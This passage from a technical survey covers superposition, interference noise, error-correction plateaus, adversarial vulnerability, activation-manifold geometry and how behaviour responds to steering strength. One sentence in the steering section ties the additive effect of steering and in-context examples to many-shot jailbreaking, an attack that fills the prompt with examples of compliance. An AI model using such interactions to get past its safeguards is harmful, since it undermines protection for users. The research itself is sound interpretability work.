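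Among m random directions, the largest overlap with any given direction is about √(2 ln m) times the typical size. For a million features, that is about 5.3 times the typical overlap of 1/64, or 0.08. Pushing the activation 10 units in some direction is a big change, because 100 nearly perpendicular unit vectors add up to an activation only about 10 units long. This push shifts a typical reading by 10/64 ≈ 0.16, no more than the existing noise. But it shifts the worst-affected reading by about 0.8, well past the threshold, and raises roughly 700 of the million readings by more than 0.5. If the push is a steering vector, these shifts are side effects, and a probe trained on one of the affected features would raise a false alarm.

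A push in most directions, though, has little effect on any single feature's reading. A push of half a unit along the feature's own direction shifts its reading by 0.5, but the same shift takes a push of 32 units in a typical direction.

There is little room for noise. At a noise level of 0.16, about 700 inactive features read above 0.5 on every ordinary input, seven times the number that are active. With 20 active features instead of 100, the noise falls to 0.07 and false readings almost disappear. Li and colleagues proved that such transitions are sharp when the numbers are large. When a layer of threshold units computes the logical AND of every pair of features, errors disappear just above a critical number of dimensions and become practically certain just below it. For 100 active features out of a million, their formulas put this critical number between about 21,000 and 29,000, depending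 on where the thresholds are set and how strictly one counts errors. The way of counting matters because an unusually large false reading for one feature can cause errors in many of the pairs that include it.

Feature directions in a trained network need not be random. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together usually ended up perpendicular, while features that rarely occurred together shared dimensions. This makes interference on ordinary inputs lower than the estimate for random directions. It doesn't reduce interference for unusual combinations of features, which an edited activation may contain.

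### Why computing in superposition calls for thresholds

A network that only stored features and read a few of them out at the end could probably tolerate some noise. Noise becomes a problem when each layer computes new features from noisy readings and passes them to the next. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how a network could compute this way with features that are either on or off.

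Their basic task is again to compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For a million features, that takes about half a trillion neurons. The other method uses fewer neurons. It connects each one to a random subset of the features, with the same bias of −1, so that the neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. To find the AND of a given pair, the network averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other active features sometimes set off a few of these neurons, but the average is nearly right as long as few features are on at once.

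The next layer inherits the remaining error, and over many layers the error can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of computation. It reads every feature, writes +1 or −1 into a small random set of neurons belonging to that feature, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number with a staircase-shaped function. One step of the staircase is

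round(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

which is 0 up to x = 1/3, climbs with a slope of 3, and stays at 1 from x = 2/3 onwards. A disturbance smaller than 1/3 disappears completely, while one larger than 2/3 turns into a full error of 1. The layer fails if interference carries a neuron more than 1/3 from its proper value, or if three or more active features write to the same neuron and their total leaves the staircase's range of −2 to 2.

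With these layers in place, a network of width d can imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, but this doubles the number of layers. For a width of 4,096, that is about 260,000 features, although the ignored factors could change this figure a lot. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the resources such computation needs.

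The staircase has plateaus and steep rises, so the theory predicts that a model computing in superposition will barely respond to small disturbances but respond strongly once they pass a certain size. Hänni and colleagues cite the plateaus in GPT-2 as "weak evidence" for such a mechanism. The theory also gives a reason to expect activations to form separate clusters. A function with bounded sensitivity can't send two almost identical inputs to 0 and 1, so clean on-or-off outputs need a gap between the "on" and "off" readings.

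These results show what a network could do, but not that training finds such a solution. The proofs assume on-or-off features of which only a few are active at once, and they describe how resource requirements grow for very large networks, not what happens at a given size. Hänni and colleagues add that their whole framing of the problem might be "thoroughly confused".

### Measuring whether error correction favours features

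An error-correction mechanism has to be selective, because suppressing every small disturbance equally would erase weak but real features along with the noise. It should therefore let a disturbance through at a smaller size when it lies along one feature than when it is spread over several.

To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation that takes the downstream change past a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions can reach on their own. Most measurements come from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, and each response is the median over 30 short web text snippets.

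For two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, they rotate the activation towards mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂ and record the plateau-breaking angle α(φ) for each mixture. They assume that the response to a displacement v has the form

R(v) = F( Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ )

where the f's are the directions that matter, each weight w is the sensitivity to one of them, and F can be any function of a single number. Setting the response equal to the threshold gives

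(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

with α₁ and α₂ the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions alone. This is the equation of a superellipse, a curve that is a circle at p = 2 and bulges out towards a square as p grows. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so p measures only how mixtures compare with pure directions. It follows from the equation that an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push to break the plateau. The factor is 1 at p = 2 and 1.12 at p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity, where each direction has an independent threshold of its own.

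At p = 2, the sum inside F is a quadratic form, vᵀAv for some matrix A. A quadratic form in d dimensions has at most d independent axes, so it cannot respond more strongly to each of a million feature directions than to their mixtures. Even with two features weighted 4 and 1, the response to a unit push is 4 along the stronger feature, 1 along the weaker and 2.5 along an even mixture, so the mixture has more effect than the weaker feature. If the weights are equal, every direction gives the same response. A mechanism that responds more strongly to every feature than to their mixtures therefore needs p above 2.

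Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p for three kinds of candidate feature direction and three kinds of control. The contrastive directions, built from matched prompts, cover 33 concepts, including gender, sentiment, French and Python, and gave 318 pairs with little overlap. The autoencoder directions are the latents of a sparse autoencoder that were most active on web text. The third kind came from MELBO, a method that searches without labels for directions with the largest downstream effect.

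| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Control: directions of greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
| Control: differences between random pairs of prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| Control: random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

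The control built from random pairs of prompts is the most demanding, because its directions are also averaged differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. The contrastive result held in all six models and under changes of layer, threshold, source text and measure of response, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

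The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5 percent larger than a pure direction does to break the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's own features. They support this with a toy network whose features they know exactly. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, two of which are active at a time. In the version with 8,192 features, a push along one inactive feature broke the plateau at a size of 4.1 to 4.3, while an even mixture of two broke it at 4.70 and a random push at 5.93. Across the three versions, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and rose with the number of features per neuron. When the tested directions had an overlap of only about 0.8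 with the true ones, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to its value in the language models.

The toy network shows that the method detects error correction where it exists, and that using slightly wrong directions would hide most of the effect. It is weaker evidence about why language models have a p of 2.3, because its weights are random apart from two tuned scaling factors and its neurons use an unusual activation function, the cube of a hyperbolic tangent. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

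### Plateaus without superposition

A simpler explanation of plateaus assumes only that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and that it reads information off along particular directions. To behave correctly, the model must give the right output even when irrelevant details vary. For example, if a model answers the same exam question after different sets of worked examples, its activations differ slightly each time. If it gets the answer right each time, its output cannot depend much on those differences. The output must therefore be fairly flat around real activations, but training does not require it to be flat around activations that no text produces.

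A model that reads features along particular directions is more sensitive to some perturbations than others. In 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation changes the reading along any one direction by about 1/64 of the perturbation's length, while a perturbation along that direction changes it by the full length. This is true even when the features are perpendicular, so plateaus and sensitive directions would both appear in a model without superposition.

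This explanation covers why a good model should be insensitive to small disturbances, but not how it becomes insensitive. Plateaus build up over many layers, so something in those layers must absorb the disturbance. Both explanations involve error correction in this broad sense, but they differ on why it arises. It might exist to remove interference, or it might be a by-product of thresholds that the model learned in order to ignore irrelevant detail.

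The exponent p rules out the version of the simpler explanation in which later layers only take linear readings, because the size of the response would then depend on a quadratic form and p would be exactly 2. A p above 2 therefore points to a nonlinear response tied to particular directions. However, a model with fewer features than dimensions could also respond this way if each feature had its own perpendicular direction and its own threshold. To show superposition, researchers would have to find more of these favoured directions than the model has dimensions, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions in a model with thousands of dimensions. They also mention that plateaus could come from a mechanism that returns activations to the region where natural ones lie, without fixed feature directions.

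Current evidence reasonably supports the claim that language models damp small disturbances, and do so slightly less along meaningful directions. Interference is a plausible reason for this, but no experiment has isolated it as the cause.

### How features enter superposition

In small networks, a slight change in the data can switch a feature into or out of superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in a single number and then recover both. Such a network can use the number for one feature and ignore the other, or store both with opposite signs, using weights of 1 and −1. Opposite signs work perfectly when only one feature is active, because a ReLU can separate positive from negative, but they fail when both are active.

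Suppose a model has one dimension for two equally important features. Each is independently active with probability q and, when active, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Storing one feature and always guessing the other's average gives an expected squared error of q/3 − q²/4. Storing both with opposite signs gives q²/3, since errors occur only when both are active. The two errors are equal at q = 4/7, and superposition has the lower error when the features are active less often than that.

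Both losses vary smoothly with q, but the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1) where the curves cross. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, and Elhage and colleagues found it both in their formulas and in the networks they trained. The discontinuity is in how the best weights change as the data vary, not in how the network responds to an activation.

Larger toy models had more than one such switch. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1 and then at 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity (the share of the time that a feature is inactive). At 1/2, the features form pairs that point in opposite directions. Individual features also clustered at 2/3 of a dimension, where three of them form a triangle, and at 2/5, where five form a pentagon. When the researchers gradually changed how often one feature in a pentagon was active, the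 shape first stretched smoothly and then changed abruptly into a different one. A small change in the training data could therefore change which features interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model, and nobody has established that large language models reorganise in the same way.

### Interference and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong output, such as an image whose altered pixels a person would hardly notice. Superposition may be one reason such changes work. In the model with a million features, switching on ten random inactive features at full strength shifts a given reading by about √10/64 ≈ 0.05. But about 700 features overlap with that reading by more than 0.05 each, and switching on any ten of those shifts it by more than 0.5.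 An ordinary input would almost never activate ten of them together, but an attacker can search for one that does.

Elhage and colleagues used toy models to test whether superposition makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the input features with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights become something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and every ε gives an attacker another way to change the output. Using attacks a tenth as long as the average input, they found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is unsurprising, because the squared error that the best attack of a fixed length can cause in one output is proportional to the sum of that output's squared weights. For unit-length features that share dimensions evenly, this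 sum equals the number of features per dimension.

They were hesitant to extend the result to real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition. They had also varied superposition by changing how sparse the data were, so the data differed between the networks they compared.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition changes adversarial vulnerability, and vice versa. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied sparsity to control superposition. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then kept sparsity fixed and trained new models on an even mix of clean and attacked inputs, which made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks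 they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large with this adversarial training as without it.

Many of the hardened models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. This result and the dip at opposite pairs suggest that the arrangement of the features affects robustness as well as their number, as Gorton and Lewis conjecture.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because no one has a way to change superposition directly in a trained image classifier. They took versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents could reconstruct its activations.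 Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis for it. However, adversarial training may also make a network discard fine detail, which would leave simpler activations that are easier to reconstruct however much their features overlap. Their finding that strong attacks raised the number of active latents in the last stage of ResNet18 from about 126 to 351 fits the interference account more directly.

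Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which interference is almost the only source of error. Each part of the input holds evidence for one class, the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, and the network has to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the rule is exact, they could recompute the right answer after every attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the right one. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempts at each attack size succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

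The close match is weak evidence because these networks are linear, and an attack that follows a linear network's gradient should end up near the predicted direction. The transfer results are more informative. When the input features were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5 percent of attacks built for one network worked on another. When the correlations were strong enough to force nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98 percent of attacks transferred. This could help explain why adversarial examples often transfer between real networks trained on similar data.

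Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which are transformers that classify images. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict how an attack affects the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Interference therefore explains the attacks well when classes have to share dimensions, and rather poorly when there is room for every class. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer by making the network use fewer dimensions. The experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not that it is necessary, as Stevinson and colleagues state explicitly.

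Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, which suggests that superposition is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They measured superposition as a network's effective number of features, F, divided by its number of neurons. F is higher when the network spreads its activity more evenly over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. It equals e^H, where H is the entropy of the latents' shares of total activity, so if 50 latents shared the activity equally, F would be 50. In networks with plenty of capacity for a simple task, adversarial training could raise F while making the network more robust. F fell when the task was harder or the network smaller. They saw this pattern in several kinds of image classifier, including ResNet18.

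Reconstruction error and the spread of activity measure overlap between features only indirectly, which may partly explain the conflict with Gorton and Lewis. A network could also gain both features and robustness if its features were arranged so that the worst combinations did less damage. Interference is a proven cause of vulnerability in toy models and probably contributes to it in image classifiers, but the number of features is a poor predictor of how vulnerable a network will be. None of these experiments used a language model, so how much interference contributes to successful attacks on language models remains unknown.

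## Whether natural activations lie on a smooth surface

Interference is most harmful when features combine in ways that ordinary text never produces. Whether an edit creates such a combination depends on the shape of the region that natural activations occupy and on whether a straight step stays inside it. Researchers usually call this region the activation manifold and picture it as a smooth surface.

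### Flat, curved and singular surfaces

On a flat surface, such as a plane, the same few directions run along the surface at every point. On a smooth curved surface, such as a sphere, these directions change from point to point, but their number stays the same and any small enough patch is nearly flat. Mathematicians call such a surface a smooth manifold.

A singular point is one where the surface doesn't look flat even in a very small patch around it. Examples are the tip of a cone, a point on the edge where two walls meet, and the point where a wire joins a sheet, because the number of dimensions changes there from one to two. A space made of smooth pieces that meet at such points is called a stratified space.

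Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to track your tangent space* that if an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, the activations form a stratified space, not a flat one. Take two perpendicular features with positive strengths, of which at most one is active at a time. Their activations form an L. The midpoint between one feature at strength 1 and the other at strength 1 has both at strength 0.5, which never happens naturally. If at most two of three features can be active together, the activations fill three flat faces that meet at a corner, like the floor and two walls of a room. Strengthening a feature that is already active keeps an activation on its face, but switching on a feature that never occurs with the active ones moves it off.

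The later layers compute a function on the whole space, and this function can be smooth along both arms of the L and through the corner, so a corner in the data surface doesn't by itself make the network respond abruptly. Any method that fits one flat patch to the data fails at the corner, though, because a patch that fits one arm has the wrong direction for the other.

### The circle of weekdays

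A surface can also be smooth everywhere and still defeat methods that assume straight lines. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle. They numbered the days α = 0 to 6 and trained a linear map from the activations to the points

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

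To test whether models use the circle, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?" They then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation.

For two points on a circle of radius R, separated by an angle θ,

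arc = Rθ

chord = 2R sin(θ/2)

distance from the chord's midpoint to the centre = R cos(θ/2)

Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle are 2π/7 apart, which gives these distances in units of the radius:

| Days apart | Arc | Chord | Chord's midpoint to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday to Tuesday) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 (Monday to Wednesday) | 1.80 | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| 3 (Monday to Thursday) | 2.69 | 1.95 | 0.22 |

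The straight route from Monday to Thursday is about a quarter shorter than the arc, but its midpoint is close to the centre, which is the average of all seven days and has no weekday near it. On any smooth curve, a short straight step of length s strays from the curve by at most about s²/(8R), where R is now the radius of the best-fitting circle at that point. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. A straight step between neighbouring days strays from the circle by only 0.10 radii, compared with 0.78 for one from Monday to Thursday. The curvature also limits probes, since a single linear probe on this plane can separate Monday from the other days but not Monday and Thursday from the other five.

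It is doubtful that the circle is a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, although adding "very late" to a day moved Mistral's activation slightly towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for activations that fill the gaps, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

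Prompts evenly split between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps either. The activation stayed in line with one of the days and moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. In web text, activations for the same day looked widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

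The later layers were also least sensitive to small changes near the activations for the seven days and more sensitive in between, as expected if each day had its own plateau. The scores for weekday names explain much but not all of this pattern. Weekdays may also be unusually discrete, and activations for a concept such as colour could lie all along their curve.

### Testing token embeddings for singular points

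A smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points, so a good fit is weak evidence that activations lie on one. The weekday circle, for example, is a smooth curve drawn through a few points that don't themselves form a curve. A useful test is one the data could fail, and researchers have built such a test for token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

The test counts how many other embeddings lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth n-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, this number grows like the volume of a ball:

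N(r) ≈ C rⁿ, so log N(r) ≈ log C + n log r

On logarithmic axes, the count then plots as a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Gentle curvature bends the line slightly, but a jump in dimension bends it sharply. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) found sharp bends for GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics, and concluded that the embeddings form a stratified space. They inferred that the models must be unstable to small perturbations. This doesn't follow, because a smooth function need not change abruptly at a corner in the data.

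In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) added the formal significance test that the 2024 work lacked. Their null hypothesis is that the surroundings of a token form a smooth surface with low curvature, and a significant change of slope at any radius rejects it. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the surface to have some thickness (they call this a fiber bundle). In a long, narrow strip, for example, the count grows with r² until the ball reaches the strip's edges, and with r after that. For such surfaces, the slope can fall as the radius grows but never rise, so only a significant rise rejects the looser hypothesis. The significance threshold was p < 0.001.

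| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Reject smooth surface | Share | Reject thickened surface too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

These shares are close to 0.1 percent, the share that a threshold of 0.001 would reject by chance if every neighbourhood were smooth. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the adjustment covers all the tokens in a vocabulary, even one rejection is strong evidence that some neighbourhood is not smooth. If it covers only the radii tried at each token, most of the rejections could be due to chance. Even then, probably not all of them are, because six of Llemma's tokens have p-values below 10⁻⁵, when only about 0.3 would be expected by chance. Multiplying each model's smallest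 p-value by its vocabulary size, to correct for testing every token, also gives about 0.01 or less. So there is fair evidence that each model has some irregular tokens, but how many is uncertain.

An irregular token may not be a singular point, because a smooth surface that bends very tightly would also fail the test. Robinson and colleagues had to judge from plots how tight a bend to allow for. They suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the irregularities, citing "affect" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but very different irregular tokens. They attribute this difference to training, but tokens rejected by chance would also differ between models.

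They also argue more broadly that the embeddings cannot form a single manifold, because their local dimension varies too much. In GPT-2, the estimates at small radii have a median of 389, and the middle half run from 20 to 531. Such high figures are hard to take literally. At a slope of 389, the number of tokens within the radius would rise from 10 to 50,000 while the radius grew by only about 2 percent, so small irregularities in spacing could change the estimate greatly. For Llemma, the median is 4,096 at small radii, the dimension of the whole space, and 11 at larger ones.

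### When singular points reach the output

Robinson and colleagues also proved a theorem about whether the network can smooth singular points away. Suppose the token embeddings lie within a smooth surface of dimension d in a space of ℓ dimensions. The model reads w tokens, and an observer collects the model's responses over m output tokens. If

m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m

then a generic transformer maps the space of input sequences into the collected output without tearing it or merging separate points. Singular points in the input space therefore remain singular in the output. The proof relies on a result from *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025).

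Describing the input takes at most wd numbers, and the output supplies mℓ. The first condition requires mℓ to be more than twice wd, which is enough for a generic smooth map to keep all points apart. Both conditions can hold only if d is less than half of ℓ. With d set to the median dimension at small radii, Mistral meets them after 97 output tokens and Pythia after 217. GPT-2 narrowly fails because it would need 1,038 tokens and its context holds 1,024. Llemma fails by a wide margin. All four models meet both conditions with the estimates from larger radii, so the uncertainty about dimension makes it uncertain whether the theorem applies.

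"Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, but a particular trained model could still be one. The theorem also guarantees that a singular point keeps its type, but not necessarily its size. A network could shrink the region around a singular point until the point is undetectable in the output, and plateaus show that trained networks do compress some regions strongly. Robinson and colleagues predict that responses are less stable for prompts with irregular tokens, but they leave measuring this to future work.

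### What the middle layers look like

The four alignment methods mostly act on middle layers, but the theorem implies little about those layers. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, while its middle-layer activation also depends on the preceding text. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argues that only the embeddings are irregular and that activations lie on a smooth surface from the first layer onwards. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, he estimated that the surface's dimension peaks at about 20 to 22 in the middle layers, and he found very low local curvature. But surfaces with low curvature can still meet at sharp corners, as the flat walls of a room do. Mabrok assumed the surface was smooth when he measured its curvature, so his results are consistent with a smooth surface but don't rule out a stratified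 one.

Measurements at individual points suggest that activations do not lie on a single surface of constant dimension. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco et al., 2026) estimated the local dimension around the last token of short texts in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. The average was higher in the middle layer examined than in the early one, and the estimates varied widely between texts within each layer. Features such as sentence length, pronouns and verb structure predicted between 44 and 55 percent of the variance in the middle layers, against about 25 percent in the early ones. Estimation error alone would not produce this dependence on grammar.

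However, each estimate used a large neighbourhood, the nearest 1,000 of 15,000 reference texts. At that scale, estimates of dimension could vary even on a smooth surface if it curves or its points are unevenly spread, and Domenichelli and colleagues caution that stable estimates are not necessarily local ones. *Less is More* (2025) reports a similarly wide range of dimension estimates with neighbourhoods of only 128 out of 60,000 tokens, though mainly in the last layer. Some researchers have already adopted a weaker assumption. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), for instance, cites the embedding tests and assumes smoothness only within small neighbourhoods of similar meaning.

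Mackey and colleagues tried to separate the straight features in an activation from the circular ones by projecting the activation onto the surface's local directions. Strengthening an active straight feature moves the activation directly away from the origin along the surface, so the feature points along a local direction and the projection should keep it. The position of a point on a circle around the origin is at right angles to the circle's local direction, so the projection should remove it. In a small network that used circles to add numbers modulo 53 and also reconstructed a sparse vector, the projection preserved the reconstruction but reduced accuracy on the addition to chance.

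They then applied it to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, and used the average Jacobian of the later layers to read off which words each part of an activation favoured. In Qwen, the straight part gave readings at least as good as those from the whole activation on all six sets of test prompts. The same was true of four sets in the other two models. Intermediate results in arithmetic were an exception. In OLMo they were easier to read from the remaining, curved part, and in Llama they were harder to read from either part alone than from the whole. This is encouraging for linear tools, because most of what the researchers could read lay along straight directions, but it also means their accuracy depends on the task.

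The experiment doesn't locate any corners. In the small network, estimating local directions from nearby activations worked less well because some neighbours came from other pieces of the surface. For the language models, Mackey and colleagues therefore estimated local directions from neighbouring token embeddings and used the Jacobian of the earlier layers to map those directions into the middle layers. This avoids mixing pieces in the middle layers, but it relies on local directions among the embeddings, where the evidence for irregular points is most direct. Mackey and colleagues didn't run the slope test on middle-layer activations, and neither did Mabrok or Domenichelli and colleagues, although the test works on any set of points.

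## How behaviour responds to stronger steering

As steering gets stronger, a model's behaviour typically changes little at first, then a lot over a short range, and at high strengths the model stops producing sensible text. Because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the steering strength, it is harder to choose how far to move the activations.

### The linear forecast

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength and v is the average activation over texts that show the behaviour minus the average over texts that don't. At α = 1, the activation moves by the distance between the two averages. Some researchers first rescale v to length 1, so α is the distance moved. Strengths from different experiments are therefore rarely comparable.

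Let s(α) be any measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the model refuses a request. The first-order approximation predicts

s(α) ≈ s(0) + α · (∇s · v)

where ∇s is the gradient of s at the original activation. If this held at every strength, doubling α would double the effect, and a single test would settle the effect of all other strengths.

A probability can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 1. The forecast is more plausible for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and equal 0 when p is 50 percent. If steering adds a fixed amount a to the log-odds per unit of strength, then

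p(α) = sigmoid(b + aα)

where b is the log-odds without steering. Suppose b = −6 and a = 2. At strengths 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the probability is 0.2, 1.8, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The slope at zero would have predicted only 1.7 percent at strength 3.

This step can occur without plateaus, even in a network whose scores respond linearly to steering, because the final softmax turns scores into probabilities. Going from 10 to 90 percent always requires an increase of about 4.4 in log-odds, so in the linear case the step spans a steering range of 4.4/a, where a is the change in log-odds per unit of steering strength.

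### A sudden shift at a predictable point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether steering adds to the log-odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements from five sets, each written to detect a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The persona would answer yes to half the statements in a set and no to the rest.

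The researchers pushed the model towards each persona in two ways at once. They steered it at 33 strengths between −10 and 10, and they put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, each already answered as the persona would answer. Their formula for the log-odds of a persona-like answer is

log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

where N is the number of example answers. The exponent k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

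N* = (−(b + aα)/γ)^(1/k)

They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The formula predicted probabilities about as well in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. A sudden behavioural shift can therefore be predictable. Because the two influences add up, a steering strength that is harmless with a short prompt can trigger a sudden shift in behaviour with a long one. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the model complying with harmful requests.

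Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts per setting, and they remark that it suits averages better than the raw data. An average can follow a gentle sigmoid even if every prompt switches abruptly, as long as the prompts switch at different strengths. The result is therefore compatible with sharp boundaries between plateaus. A high correlation is also easier to get when most of the values are close to 0 or 1.

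The rule holds only for steering strengths from −3 to 3 with three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the other two. At larger strengths, the share of persona-like answers drifts to 50 percent, even when the prompt contains many examples. In one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Why individual words rise and then fall

The probability of a whole concept can rise steadily while the probabilities of the words that express it change quite differently. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for a much simplified model that turns each prompt into an activation, multiplies the activation by one matrix to get a score for every word, and applies softmax. They assumed that every concept is a separate set of words, that each prompt contains words from only one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities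 in its training data exactly.

For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the texts in P minus its average log-probability after the texts in N. Because the model is linear up to the softmax, adding αv to the activation adds αM(z) to the word's score, apart from a constant that all words share. Its probability therefore becomes

p(z, α) = p(z, 0) · exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all words)

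A word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering raises this average by moving probability to words with high M. The average eventually rises above the M of most words, which then start to lose probability, and only the words with the highest M keep gaining.

In a made-up example with a steering vector for joy, "happy" has M = 2 and starts at 4 percent, "ecstatic" has M = 3 and starts at 1 percent, and all other words have M = −1:

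| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 35% | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| 2 | 34% | 64% | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 99.95% | 0.05% |

At strength 2, the concept is practically certain to appear, and stronger steering only narrows the vocabulary. A real model steered this strongly might repeat one word.

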